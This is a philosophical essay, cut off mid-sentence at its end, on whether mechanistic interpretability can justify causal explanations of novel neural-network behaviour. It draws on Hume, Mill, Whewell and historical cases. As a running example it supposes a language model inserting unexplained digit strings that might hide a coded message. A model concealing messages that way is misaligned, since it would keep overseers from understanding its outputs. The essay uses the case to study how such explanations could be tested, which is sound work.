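# Can Mechanistic Explanations of Unprecedented Model Behaviour Be Justified?

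## What counts as an unprecedented behaviour, and what does a mechanistic explanation claim?

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of machine-learning research that explains what neural networks do by describing their internal mechanisms. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends mostly on a very large set of numbers, called weights, that nobody writes by hand. Instead, a training procedure starts with random weights and adjusts them in small steps until the network's outputs on many examples are close to the desired ones. Developers design this procedure, but in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms it produces, according to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review by 29 researchers.

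Some of what trained networks do has no counterpart in earlier systems. For the purposes of explanation, a behaviour is unprecedented when it belongs to no type of behaviour whose cause is already established. Researchers who explain such a behaviour have to name its cause without relying on similar cases whose causes are known. David Hume argued that only experience of similar cases connects effects with causes, which suggests that this may be impossible. Researchers still propose such explanations, using a small set of tools.

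### How a trained network computes

A language model takes text, split into tokens (words or parts of words), and returns a probability for every possible next token. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by weights, adds up the products and applies a fixed rule, such as replacing a negative total with zero. A single unit, or neuron, might have the weights 2 and −4. If it receives 3 and 1, the total is 3 × 2 − 1 × 4 = 2, and it passes on 2. With inputs of 3 and 2, it passes on 0 because the total is −2. Most language models are transformers, whose layers also contain attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another.

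Activations are the numbers a network computes at an internal point while it processes one input. Unlike the weights, which stay fixed after training, they change with every input.

People can't interpret a list of several thousand activations, so researchers look for features, which are properties of the input or of the computation that, they claim, the network represents in its activations. Single neurons respond to several unrelated things, so researchers could not match each neuron to one feature, as they had hoped. Many researchers now suppose that a feature corresponds to a direction, meaning a fixed pattern across many neurons that can be present more or less strongly. In 2024 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described such a pattern for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. It was active when the model read about the bridge in English, Japanese, Chinese or Greek.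 Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers use "feature" both for the property (the bridge) and for the internal pattern that represents it. This ambiguity causes some trouble because evidence about what a network represents need not settle where it represents it, or vice versa.

Researchers usually look for candidate features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to approximate the model's activations as sums of a few patterns from a large dictionary. Sharkey and colleagues report a test on GPT-4 with a dictionary of 16 million patterns. When the approximations replaced the real activations, the model predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computation. The dictionary therefore leaves part of the activations undescribed, and that part may be important.

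A probe starts with a property that the researcher chooses. The researcher labels many inputs according to whether they have the property, then trains a simple classifier to predict the label from the network's activations. This method can only find properties that somebody thought of beforehand, which is a handicap when the mechanism may be unfamiliar. A successful probe also shows only that an observer can decode the information, not that the network uses it. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) draw this distinction in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, and cite work in which language models encoded linguistic properties that their task did not require.

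A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers claim carries out a particular task. The standard example comes from GPT-2 small, an early language model, which continues "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". In 2023, Wang and colleagues traced this behaviour to a group of attention heads. Some detect that "John" occurs twice, and others, called name movers, copy a name from earlier in the text to the end. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) treats finding the responsible components and working out what they compute as separate phases of research, and it is possible to succeed at one without the other.

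### Intervening on the network

Researchers test claims about a model's components by changing them, for example through ablation, which removes a component's contribution. In the example above, a researcher might set the output of one name mover head to zero and see whether "Mary" becomes less probable. If it does, the head mattered, but the head may have mattered even if the probability doesn't fall, because later components can partly make up for the loss. Hu and colleagues cite measurements of this self-repair, whose size varies from input to input. *reward-lens* (2026), which presents a software library for such experiments, notes that setting a component to zero may also put the rest of the network in a state that never arose in training.

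Activation patching replaces an activation from one input with the activation from another. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it in three runs:

1. The researcher runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and saves the activations.
2. The researcher runs it on "The Colosseum is in" and records the output.
3. The researcher repeats the second run but overwrites one component's activation with the saved one.

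If "Paris" now appears in place of "Rome", that component probably helps to produce the answer. To measure the effect, Zhang and Nanda take the model's raw score for "Paris" minus its score for "Rome" in each run and compute

(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted),

where "clean" is the Eiffel Tower run and "corrupted" the Colosseum run. Suppose the difference is 4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and 2 after patching. The effect is then 6/8, so the patch has restored three quarters of the original preference.

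The same swap works in reverse. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that putting clean activations into the corrupted run shows what restores a behaviour, while putting corrupted activations into the clean run shows what breaks it. Neither direction reveals what the two prompts have in common, such as the fact that the answer is a city. Results also depend on how the researcher corrupts the prompt. Zhang and Nanda repeated a well-known experiment on factual recall in GPT-2 XL, in which adding random noise to the subject of the sentence had produced a peak in the effect at a group of middle layers. When they swapped in a different subject instead, as with the Colosseum, the peak largely disappeared. Across their settings, it was two to five times higher with noise. They suspect that noise partly breaks the network's normal workings, and they recommend swapping the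 subject instead.

Steering adds a chosen direction to a model's activations to change its behaviour. The Decoder reported that Claude began to identify itself with the Golden Gate Bridge when researchers set the feature for the bridge to ten times its normal maximum. This is good evidence that the direction can make Claude talk about the bridge, but weaker evidence about what the feature does in ordinary conversations, where it never gets near that strength.

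### Where the novelty lies

Sometimes the behaviour itself is new. Neural networks predict a protein's structure from its sequence, which people cannot do unaided, so researchers have no human procedure to look for inside them.

Sometimes a familiar behaviour has a new mechanism. Modular addition is the arithmetic of clocks, in which nine o'clock plus five hours is two o'clock. A person adds the numbers and subtracts twelve. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small transformer that learned to do such sums by a Fourier transform strategy, roughly by turning the numbers into waves and combining those. Researchers understood this only afterwards. Sines and cosines had been in textbooks for centuries, but nobody expected to find them used this way.

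The parts of a mechanism may also be new, in that the network computes with features that people have no concept for. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish machine concepts that a person could learn with effort from "alien concepts", which no explanation could translate into human terms. They conjecture that few or no alien concepts are vital to what networks do. They acknowledge that they offer no argument for this conjecture, but hold that the whole field depends on some version of it.

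A model may produce a startling behaviour by combining familiar mechanisms in an unusual way, and it may also use a method no one has seen before to produce ordinary behaviour. The strangeness of an output is therefore poor evidence about the strangeness of its cause.

Whether a behaviour counts as new depends on how one describes it. Sharkey and colleagues mention image classifiers that identified fish partly by the fingers of the anglers holding them. This is routine if described as labelling photographs of fish correctly. If it is described as taking human fingers as a sign of fish, it looks bizarre, and someone seeing it for the first time might well call it unprecedented. It is familiar again if described as relying on whatever accompanied the label in the training pictures, and the general cause is known because training rewards any cue that predicts the label. This broadest description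 explains why the network came to rely on fingers, but not which components detect them or how those components affect the answer.

Calling a behaviour unprecedented is therefore partly a bet that no broader description would let an established cause explain it. It seems sensible to settle the description first. Hu and colleagues ask researchers to specify what they want to explain precisely enough to determine what kind of organisation an explanation must capture. Williams and colleagues recommend studying the behaviour carefully, including edge cases and patterns of breakdown, before and during the search for a mechanism.

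### Worth investigating and worth believing

"Justified" can mean worth investigating or worth believing, and the two are easy to confuse. An explanation, even a hunch, is worth investigating if it fits what little is known and a test would be informative for the effort it takes. Being worth believing is a higher standard, which requires evidence that favours the explanation over its rivals.

Sharkey and colleagues insist that a description of what a component does is a hypothesis until someone has validated it, and they say that confusing hypotheses with conclusions is "regrettably" common in the field. One of their examples concerns BERT, an earlier language model. When people interpreted a given direction by looking at the texts that most strongly activated it, they reached dramatically different interpretations depending on which collection the texts came from. That evidence was not enough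 to accept any of the interpretations without further testing. Similar exercises have produced plausible interpretations even for arbitrarily chosen directions.

The gap between the two standards is probably wider for an unprecedented behaviour. Speculation is more valuable when there is no existing explanation, but it also has no support from earlier successes in explaining behaviour by the same kind of cause.

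### What the explanation adds to a good fit

Williams and colleagues use a formulation from the philosophy of science in which a mechanism is a set of entities and activities organised to produce a phenomenon. A mechanistic explanation identifies these and describes how they produce the phenomenon. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) observes that interpretability researchers have no agreed formal definition of such an explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose a definition with four conditions.

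The explanation must be *model-level*, meaning that it covers the network itself, which only turns an input into probabilities, and not the surrounding software that picks words, calls tools or links models together. This restriction matters, since Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede that groups of interacting models may behave in ways that no analysis of the individual models explains well.

A mechanistic explanation must be *ontic*, meaning that the things it mentions exist. Their example of a failure is the explanation that a pen fell off a desk because the aether pushed a bottle into it. This explanation has the right causal structure, but the aether doesn't exist.

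The explanation must be *causal-mechanistic*, meaning that it leads from cause to effect step by step without gaps. "The cube is heavy because it is made of tungsten" mentions only real things but gives no steps. "Metals expand when heated" states a law without giving the steps behind it. A causal-mechanistic explanation would be that heating a metal rod makes its atoms vibrate harder and so sit further apart, which lengthens the rod.

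Lastly, the explanation must be *falsifiable*. Ayonrinde and Jaburi do not discuss this condition separately, but in the usual sense, which comes from Karl Popper, it means that some possible observation would count against the explanation.

The ontic condition is the hardest to check when the parts are new. Ayonrinde and Jaburi admit that there may be no direct test of whether a feature is real. They argue that if an explanation predicts the activations well at every layer, and interventions support its account of what those activations represent, it would be a remarkable coincidence for the explanation to be far from the truth. The coincidence would be less remarkable if many incompatible explanations would have done equally well.

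The same concern with what happens inside the network leads them to distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it yields the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful, over some range of inputs, to the extent that the intermediate values it gives for each layer closely match the model's own activations there. For example, suppose a network has mastered clock arithmetic by using waves. The explanation "It adds the numbers and subtracts twelve when the total is too large" predicts every answer but is false as an account of how the network computes them.

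A mechanistic explanation must also do more than match the network's activations closely. A printout of every multiplication the network performs would match them perfectly, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi grant that this "straightforward explanation" always exists, but it is of little use because it is not concise and picks out no features. A mechanistic explanation also claims that a part plays a particular role, and showing that the part matters does not establish that claim. Hu and colleagues give an example from neuroscience. Suddenly silencing one brain region stops a zebra finch from singing, but after permanent damage to the same region the song recovers. The sudden loss had disturbed circuits downstream, so the first experiment showed that singing depended on the region at that moment, but not what the region did.

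Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare the position of someone making such a claim about a neural network to that of a physicist who could see and move every particle at will. An investigator who has the model knows every weight and can record every activation without error, repeat any experiment exactly and change any number in the middle of a computation. Biologists have no comparable access to what they study. But the features and roles that would make sense of these numbers can't be read directly from them. The investigator has to postulate them, much as physicists once postulated particles, and then find out whether the postulate was right. When a network does something that falls under no type of behaviour with an established cause, what could justify belief in a particular account of the mechanism behind it? Is it enough that the proposed mechanism resembles causes already understood, that experiments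 on the network support it, or that it predicts what the network will do next?

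## Can the cause of a wholly new kind of effect be inferred?

The best-known argument that it can't comes from a debate about God. Hume, in *Of a Particular Providence and of a Future State*, the eleventh section of his *Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), examines the design argument, which infers an intelligent creator from the order of nature. The section is a conversation. A friend of the narrator plays the philosopher Epicurus, who is defending himself before the Athenians for denying divine providence. He grants his accusers their inference from the world to a designer, and argues that nothing further follows from it, such as rewards after death. In the last paragraph, the narrator questions the part that the friend had granted. He offers this only as a difficulty, "without insisting on it". In numbered steps, his reasoning is:

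1. Experience, observation and analogy are the only reasonable guides from an effect to its cause.
2. They support such an inference only if people have regularly found effects of that kind together with causes of some kind.
3. A wholly singular effect belongs to no known kind.
4. Therefore, nobody has found effects of its kind together with causes of any kind.
5. Therefore, nobody can infer anything about its cause.

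People infer fire from smoke because they have often seen the two together, which Hume calls constant conjunction. Nobody has watched universes come into being, so nobody can infer a maker from a universe in this way. The same problem seems to apply to an unprecedented behaviour of a neural network, since nobody has seen that kind of behaviour together with its cause before.

This argument is separate from Hume's more famous doubt about induction, which is that no reasoning convinces us that unobserved cases must resemble observed ones. That doubt applies even to familiar inferences, such as the one from smoke to fire. Here Hume takes ordinary causal inference for granted and claims that a wholly new kind of effect lacks what such inference relies on. The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion has to reject a premise or show that it doesn't apply.

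### Predicting from a hidden cause

In a note to the same section, Hume adds the maxim that if we know a cause only through certain effects, we can't infer new effects from it. We may credit the cause only with the qualities needed to produce what we have seen. If a weight on one side of a balance lifts ten ounces on the other, it weighs more than ten ounces, but we have no reason to think it weighs more than a hundred. A painting by Zeuxis is evidence that he could paint, but not that he could carve marble. A new effect would require a different or greater quality than those we inferred, and the old effects give no evidence of it. Hume even rejects the reply that the cause might continue to act as before, because that too is an assumption about another time and place.

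The narrator objects that people make such predictions constantly. Someone who sees a half-finished building surrounded by bricks and tools expects the builders to finish it. Someone who finds one human footprint on a beach concludes that the other foot left a print too, which the sea has washed away. The friend answers that these predictions depend on what we already know about people. From the mark in the sand alone, we could infer only that something of a matching shape made it, and we infer a second foot because we have experience of human bodies.

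He then warns that people tacitly put themselves in the creator's place and assume it will do what they would have done. This is often reasonable with other people, because experience shows that a person's intentions are connected, so that one is evidence of others, but we have no such experience of a being very different from us.

Suppose that a language model starts putting unexplained strings of digits into its longer answers. A person who did this might be keeping notes or sending messages in code. Hume would let us conclude from the digits alone that something about the model leads it to print digits in answers like these. The claim that it is hiding a message also assumes a plan and creates expectations about what the model will do elsewhere. The comparison with people is closer here than in Hume's case, since developers train language models on human writing. But after that training,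 many different internal causes would produce human-looking output, so the resemblance is weaker evidence of a human-like cause than it appears.

### Is any effect wholly singular?

Swinburne (1968), in *The Argument from Design*, defends the inference to a creator and rejects step 3. He points out that cosmologists reach well-tested conclusions about the universe, and anthropologists about the origins of the human race, although each subject is the only one of its kind that we know. He argues that whether something is unique depends on how we describe it, since anything we can describe is unique under some descriptions but not under others. For example, the universe and the solar system can both be described as a number of material bodies distributed in empty space. Similarly, the strings of digits may be unlike anything a model has printed before and still be text that a transformer produced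 by multiplying and adding numbers.

Hume's defenders have not accepted this. Gaskin (1976) replied to Swinburne's paper in *The Design Argument*, and *Science, Confirmation, and the Theistic Hypothesis* judges that Gaskin's criticisms on this point succeed. The footprint example suggests one answer. Hume can agree that the mark fits many descriptions, including "a shape in the sand", but he needs one under which experience has connected effects with causes, such as "a human footprint". "Bodies in empty space" doesn't qualify, since nobody has observed what generally makes such collections. Cosmology doesn't help much either, because cosmologists explain one state of the universe by other states, using laws they learned from its parts, whereas the design argument infers a cause of the whole.

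This answer seems right, but it makes the argument less absolute. An effect can be described in many ways, some of which connect it with more past experience than others, so it is not simply old or new. When the description is broad, the cause is often known but leaves out most of what one wanted to know, as with the image classifier that relied on anglers' fingers.

Swinburne also attacks step 2. He thinks that science has refuted it if it means that we can infer an unobserved cause only when we have observed others of exactly its kind. For example, moving billiard balls exert pressure on the walls of a container. Gases exert similar pressure, so, in the absence of a better explanation, they probably consist of particles that resemble billiard balls except where the evidence requires a difference, as in size. Physicists drew this kind of conclusion without seeing the particles. Such an inference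 can weaken as the proposed cause has to differ more from the familiar one. Nineteenth-century physicists explained light as a wave in an elastic solid, the aether, but light behaved so unlike waves in ordinary solids that they had to give the aether one peculiar property after another, and they eventually judged the argument for it very weak.

This example is a weaker objection to Hume than Swinburne suggests, because step 1 includes analogy among the guides, and Hume asks only that the cause and effect resemble others we know. But if resemblance is enough, an effect is "wholly singular" only when it resembles nothing at all, and it is hard to think of such an effect. Hume's argument then supports only the weaker conclusion that the less an effect resembles those with known causes, the less we can infer about its cause from resemblance. Whether a good explanation must name a known kind of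 cause is a further dispute, which goes back to the idea of a vera causa.

### What the background contributes

*Science, Confirmation, and the Theistic Hypothesis* restates Hume's objection in terms of probability. The universe has no reference class, meaning a collection of similar cases in which one could count how often something happens. The objection is that nobody can therefore say how probable the universe is on any hypothesis about its origin, so its existence can't be evidence for any such hypothesis.

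In his later work, Swinburne uses Bayes' theorem, which gives the probability of a hypothesis h after some evidence e, given background knowledge k:

P(h | e and k) = P(e | h and k) × P(h | k) / P(e | k).

Suppose the police find Smith's fingerprints on a murder weapon. How strongly this counts against him depends on background facts. The prints count for less if they would probably have been there anyway, and Smith's guilt was already more likely if he had repeatedly threatened the victim. But if the evidence e is the existence of the entire universe, no empirical facts are left to serve as the background k. Swinburne then has to rely mainly on simplicity to judge how probable each hypothesis was to begin with.

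For a trained network, k includes how the layers are arranged, what each unit computes from its inputs and how the training procedure adjusted the weights. Some investigators also know the training data. A strange output is a small new fact about a system that people built. This background knowledge is probably the largest difference between Hume's case and that of the investigators, and it doesn't depend on finding a similar earlier behaviour. It still leaves many hypotheses open, since the same facts about layers and training hold for almost everything the network does.

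### One careful experiment

Hume had already allowed an exception to step 2. In *Of the causes of belief*, a section of his earlier *Treatise of Human Nature*, he writes that we may learn a particular cause "merely by one experiment, provided it be made with judgment". The experimenter must first remove every irrelevant circumstance. This is awkward for Hume, because he explains causal belief as a habit, and a single instance can't form a habit.

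Hume replies that the habit behind this inference comes from our other experience. Although we have seen the particular effect only once, millions of other experiences have taught us that "like objects, plac'd in like circumstances, will always produce like effects", and we apply that general principle to the single experiment. The inference still requires many observed conjunctions, but they needn't be of this kind of cause with this kind of effect.

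Step 2 should therefore be that experience supports inferring a cause if people have regularly found such causes and effects together, *or* if one careful experiment has shown what produces the effect. The conclusion then no longer follows, because a behaviour may belong to no known kind and still be open to experiment. Hume's conclusion still holds for the universe, since nobody can vary the circumstances in which it began. It also holds for a new behaviour that nobody has yet experimented on.

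Hume, in *Rules by which to judge of causes and effects*, lists eight rules for such experiments. The cause must be next to its effect, precede it and be constantly united with it. The fourth rule is that the same cause always produces the same effect, and that the same effect never has a different cause. This is what allows someone to extend a clear experiment to every phenomenon of the same kind without waiting for repetitions. The others are easiest to follow with the digits in mind:

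- If several different prompts lead to digits, the cause is something that they share (rule 5).
- If two nearly identical runs differ in whether digits appear, the cause lies in whatever differs between the runs (rule 6). Later philosophers made this comparison into the method of difference.
- If more of something brings more digits and less of it brings fewer, it is part of the cause (rule 7).
- If a component is fully active for some time and no digits appear, it is not the sole cause (rule 8).

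Hume adds a caution to the seventh rule. Reducing a pleasant warmth makes it less pleasant, but increasing it doesn't always make it more pleasant, because too much heat hurts. The same caution applies to steering a model at several times a feature's normal maximum, as Anthropic did with the Golden Gate Bridge feature.

He also admits that rules like these are easy to invent but extremely difficult to apply. Every phenomenon comes mixed with many circumstances. Only further experiments can show whether one of them was essential, and the same question arises about those experiments. The "one experiment" of the *Treatise* therefore usually depends on many others that showed which circumstances could be ignored.

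### When only the behaviour is available

Many people who study a model can send it text and read its replies but can't see its activations. They can still experiment. If they delete one sentence from the prompt and the digits disappear, they have some evidence that the sentence matters. If all forty long answers so far have contained digits, they can reasonably expect digits in the next one. Taken literally, Hume forbids assuming that a cause will continue to act as before. That seems too strict here, given how much he relies elsewhere on like objects producing like effects.

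The difficulty begins with inferring what is inside a network, because different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. On a twelve-hour clock there are 144 possible sums, and a network that combines waves gives the same answer to every one as a person who adds the two numbers and subtracts twelve when necessary. So the second half of Hume's fourth rule, that the same effect never arises from a different cause, is not true of networks, though it would make the inference much easier if it were.

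Bayes' theorem makes the consequence exact. For two rival hypotheses, one can divide one instance of the formula by the other. P(e | k) then cancels, which leaves

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(e | h₁ and k) / P(e | h₂ and k).

Suppose someone starts with odds of 9 to 1 that the network uses the familiar method. Each correct answer is equally probable on both hypotheses, so it multiplies the odds by 1, and they are still 9 to 1 after all 144 sums. The initial confidence came from resemblance to people, and correct answers can't show whether it was justified. Mistakes might be more informative, if one method would lead to them and the other wouldn't.

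Now suppose the investigator gains access to the activations and finds a pattern that is twenty times as probable if the network uses waves. The odds against the wave method become 9 to 20, so its probability is about 69%. The numbers are invented, but one internal measurement can make an initially improbable method the more probable one, even when the complete record of the network's answers could not.

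Hume's maxim is also most useful when behaviour is the only evidence. An investigator who supposes that the digits conceal a plan, and then predicts deception in an unrelated task, relies on a quality of the supposed cause that the digits gave no evidence for. Swinburne thinks that the rule behind the maxim, that we must proportion a cause to its effects, would end science. His reason is that a scientist who reported only that the cause of an effect has the power to produce it would tell us nothing, so explanations have to credit causes with something more. Beaudoin's *On Some Criticisms of Hume's Principle of Proportioning Cause to Effect* defends Hume's use of the rule against Swinburne.

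Both sides have a point, because the rule is more plausible as a limit on what one may believe than on what one may try out. Hume's friend allows everyone "the liberty of conjecture" about causes, but objects when they treat the consequences as established. A researcher may conjecture that the digits are notes which the model uses later in its answer. If so, changing a digit should change the rest of the answer, and anyone who can edit the text and have the model continue from there can check. If the answer does change, a cause in proportion to the evidence has to account for both the digits and the change. The conjecture was already worth investigating, and this result would bring it somewhat closer to being worth believing, although other mechanisms could also make a model sensitive to digits in its own text.

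### When the internals are available

Hume thought that hidden causes could be discovered. Millican's *Notes on Hume on Causation* collects passages in which Hume describes nature as full of "springs and principles" too small or too remote to see, and says that closer scrutiny traces irregular effects to opposing causes. In one passage, Hume calls the human body a very complicated machine whose irregular behaviour does not prove that its internal workings are irregular. In another, an obliging person gives a bad-tempered answer because of a toothache. Someone who knew only about the answer might have attributed it to a previously unseen side of the person's character.

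Researchers can inspect a trained network's inner states by recording activations in runs where the digits appear and in runs where they don't. Hume's maxim applies to causes known only through their effects, so it doesn't apply here. Researchers can also collect the constant conjunctions that step 2 requires, even for a behaviour that no earlier system showed, by checking whether a certain activation accompanies the digits across hundreds of prompts. The prompts have to vary, because repeating a run with the same weights, input and random choices produces the same numbers and adds no evidence.

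The researcher, however, also has to change the activation and see what happens, because looking inside the model is not enough to identify a cause. Hume begins his rules by denying that we can identify a cause by merely surveying an object, since as far as reason alone can tell, "any thing may produce any thing". Millican also quotes Hume's view that one event following another does not make them cause and effect unless the relation holds in several instances. Even an activation that regularly accompanies the digits might play no part in producing them, just as a probe can decode information that the network never uses.

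Hume's sixth rule suits networks unusually well, because a researcher can repeat a run with the same weights and prompt and change one activation, whereas in most of nature two situations differ in many ways at once. If the digits vanish, that change and everything it altered downstream made the difference. His eighth rule also helps, because a component that is often active without any digits must need something else to produce them. The seventh is less reliable, because Hume supposes that removing part of a cause always removes a proportionate part of the effect, and self-repair in networks breaks that proportion.

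Access to the internals therefore removes much of the support for Hume's conclusion, but leaves two of his worries in place. One is that experience of familiar circumstances may be a poor guide to new ones. In *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding*, Hume discusses the inhabitants of Sumatra, who had only seen liquid water and had no experience of a Russian winter. They could guess from analogy what severe cold would do to water, but they would guess wrong, because water hardens suddenly at its freezing point rather than gradually as it cools. A researcher who has tested a mechanism only on short prompts has a similar problem with very long ones. The network's weights are the same, but the circumstances are different, and the network may switch to a different mechanism at some length that nobody has tested.

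The other worry is about how the researcher interprets an activation. Instruments can record the activation, but not that it represents a hidden message. If a researcher names a pattern "hidden message" only because it is active whenever the digits appear, then the feature is once again a cause known only by its effects. Hume would let the researcher say that the pattern accompanies the digits and, after an experiment, that it helps to produce them, but not yet predict from the name that the same pattern will be active when the model conceals something else.

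## Must an explanation resemble causes already known?

Hume's argument depends on the resemblance between new cases and old ones. Some scientists and philosophers have gone further and required anyone explaining a new phenomenon to name a kind of cause already known to exist. On a more modest view, resemblance to known causes is evidence for an explanation, and other evidence can make up for a lack of resemblance.

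### True causes

Isaac Newton's first rule of reasoning, in the third book of his *Principia*, is to admit only causes that are both true and sufficient to explain the appearances. Sufficient causes are easy to invent. René Descartes, for example, had supposed that whirlpools of invisible matter carry the planets round the sun. Such whirlpools would explain the orbits, but nobody had any other reason to believe in them. Newton's rule seems to require such a reason, although, as John Stuart Mill remarked in *A System of Logic* (1843), Newton did not define a true cause, or vera causa, very explicitly.

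The astronomer John Herschel tried to do so in his *Preliminary Discourse on the Study of Natural Philosophy* (1830), which, Pence notes, other philosophers of the day credited with reviving the subject. For Herschel, true causes are those that we know to exist in nature and have not invented for the occasion. He discusses seashells found in rocks high above the sea. Some writers attributed them to a "plastic virtue" in the soil, which Herschel dismissed as a figment. Others suggested that pilgrims, who carried scallop shells, had dropped them. Pilgrims do drop shells, but not nearly enough to account for those in the rocks. The best explanation was that shellfish had lived and died on the sea floor, which later rose. People had observed both processes, and together they could produce the whole effect.

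For Herschel, resemblance allowed a scientist to extend a known cause to cases where nobody could observe it. When we whirl a stone in a sling, we feel ourselves pulling on the string. The moon circles the earth in a similar way, so he thought we could hardly deny that a similar pull acts on the moon. Charles Lyell applied the same standard in geology, against rivals who explained the rocks by great catastrophes that nobody had witnessed.

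William Whewell had discussed scientific method with Herschel since their student days in Cambridge, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William Whewell*, but he objected to the rule. He asked how scientists could ever discover a new cause if they may choose only among causes they already know. Allowing causes that are merely similar to known ones doesn't help much, because somebody would have to say which similarities matter.

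Whewell's alternative was consilience, the agreement of conclusions drawn from separate classes of fact. Newton had inferred gravitation from the motions of the moon and planets. The same force explained the precession of the equinoxes, a slow turning of the earth's axis caused by the pull of the sun and moon on the bulge at the equator. Whewell thought a cause might be an invention if it explains only the facts it was inferred from, but that we should accept it as real when a quite different class of facts leads to it too. A cause can pass this test even if it was unfamiliar beforehand.

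Mill agreed that we need not know the cause in advance, since we would otherwise lose our best opportunities to discover new ones. But he insisted that the cause must be "in its own nature susceptible of being proved by other evidence", and he did not think that consilience provided such proof. Two conflicting hypotheses may both explain the known facts, and probably many others would too, but we cannot conceive of them because nothing in our experience resembles them. He was also unimpressed when a hypothesis correctly predicted a new fact. He argued that if light already behaves like waves in an elastic fluid in many respects, it is not surprising that it does so in one more.

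Whewell correctly argued from consilience that light behaves as a wave, and Mill was right to doubt the fluid called the aether.

Mill's version of the rule drops the requirement that a cause resemble known ones, and it suits neural networks well. It allows a feature or circuit to be unlike any that researchers have described before, provided they can look for evidence of it other than the behaviour it explains. They can do this by examining the model's activations.

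### Neptune and Vulcan

By the 1840s, Uranus was straying from the path Newton's theory predicted. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier supposed that an unknown planet further out was pulling on it, and calculated from the deviations where that planet should be. On 23 September 1846, Johann Galle in Berlin found Neptune within one degree of that position.

In 1859, Le Verrier reported a similar problem with Mercury. The point where Mercury comes closest to the sun moves slowly round, and it was moving faster than the pull of the known planets could explain. He calculated the excess as 38 seconds of arc per century, later revised to 43 (a second of arc is 1/3600 of a degree). He again proposed unseen matter, this time a planet or a group of smaller bodies inside Mercury's orbit. A country doctor reported seeing a dark spot cross the sun, and the supposed planet was named Vulcan. Astronomers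 searched for it for decades, but nobody could confirm a sighting. In 1915, Albert Einstein derived the extra 43 seconds from general relativity, his new theory of gravity, without any additional matter.

Le Verrier inferred Neptune and Vulcan in the same way, and both were the most familiar kind of cause in astronomy. If anything, the inference to Vulcan had more support, because the method had already worked once. Familiarity therefore couldn't show which inference was right. Vulcan lacked the independent evidence that Mill demanded and that Galle's telescope had provided for Neptune.

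A rule that allowed only known kinds of cause would also have excluded Einstein's explanation before anyone could examine it. But an unfamiliar explanation isn't necessarily a good one. In 1894, Asaph Hall suggested that gravity weakens with the distance to the power 2.00000016 instead of 2, a number he had chosen to fit Mercury's orbit. Later calculations of the moon's motion ruled this out. Einstein adjusted nothing to fit Mercury's orbit, and his theory also predicted how far the sun would bend starlight, which astronomers measured in 1919. This is the kind of agreement between separate classes of fact that Whewell had in mind.

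Le Verrier was still right to look for a planet first, because the hypothesis was easy to test and the same kind of explanation had worked before. So resemblance to a known cause seems to count in a hypothesis's favour, though how much depends on what the resemblance consists of.

### When resemblance is evidence

An analogy may suggest a hypothesis without supporting it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* treats suggestion and support as distinct roles, though not entirely separable ones. A simple argument for support is that two things are alike in some respects and one has a further property, so the other probably has it too. This form of argument supports far too many conclusions. For example, Thomas Reid argued in 1785 that other planets may have inhabitants because, like the earth, they circle the sun and get their light from it, and some have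 moons.

Mary Hesse, in *Models and Analogies in Science* (1966), sorted the properties of two systems into three groups: those we know they share (the positive analogy), those we know differ (the negative analogy), and those we haven't yet compared (the neutral analogy). For example, sound and light both reflect, and pitch corresponds to colour, but we hear one and see the other. Whether light needs a medium, as sound does, belonged to the neutral analogy until experiments moved it to the negative one. Hesse also required that the properties within each system be causally connected and that the differences not include anything essential to how the familiar system works, so adding more similarities is not enough to justify an analogy.

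The philosopher Paul Bartha requires an argument from analogy to have a "prior association", a known connection in the familiar system between the shared properties and the one we want to carry over. There must also be some reason to think the connection could hold in the new system, and no known difference that would break it. Reid's argument fails this test because nobody knew of any connection between having a moon and having inhabitants. Liquid water would be a better basis, since we know why life on Earth depends on it. Even a good analogy establishes only that its conclusion is plausible enough to take seriously, which is more a reason to investigate it than to believe it.

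John Norton doubts that any general form of argument justifies analogical inferences. As *Analogical reasoning as an inference scheme* summarises his view, we have to accept or reject each analogy by judging the facts of the case. One of his examples is Galileo's discovery of mountains on the moon. Galileo saw points of light in the moon's dark part that grew and joined the bright part, much as sunrise on earth lights mountain tops before valleys. The inference is good because light travels in straight lines and opaque bodies cast shadows in both places. Once we state that fact, we no longer need the comparison with the earth. Bartha (2020) grants that there is no universal formal schema for analogy, but an investigator can still use his conditions to decide what sort of fact to look for.

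### A theory of the brain applied to a language model

Psychology is a tempting source of explanations for language models, and researchers have used it to attribute a model's misbehaviour to a "persona" it adopts. In the most detailed recent example, from Anthropic, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew, Pearce et al., 2026) argues that some of Claude's activations play the role that a theory of consciousness assigns to a "global workspace" in the brain.

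According to this theory, which Bernard Baars introduced in 1988, the brain contains many specialised processors that work in parallel and outside awareness. Information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace of limited capacity that all the processors can read. "Conscious" here means available for speech, reasoning and deliberate control. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether Claude has experiences.

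If the theory is right, people should also be able to hold reportable information in mind on purpose, reason with it in steps and use it for whatever a task requires. Well-practised activities should carry on without it. The workspace should hold little at a time and broadcast its contents widely. Dehaene and Naccache developed a neuronal version of the theory with Jean-Pierre Changeux. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they add its prediction of ignition, a sudden switch by which a stimulus either takes over the workspace or quickly fades.

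Gurnee and colleagues began with reportability alone and looked for activations that dispose the model to say particular words. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, works in three steps:

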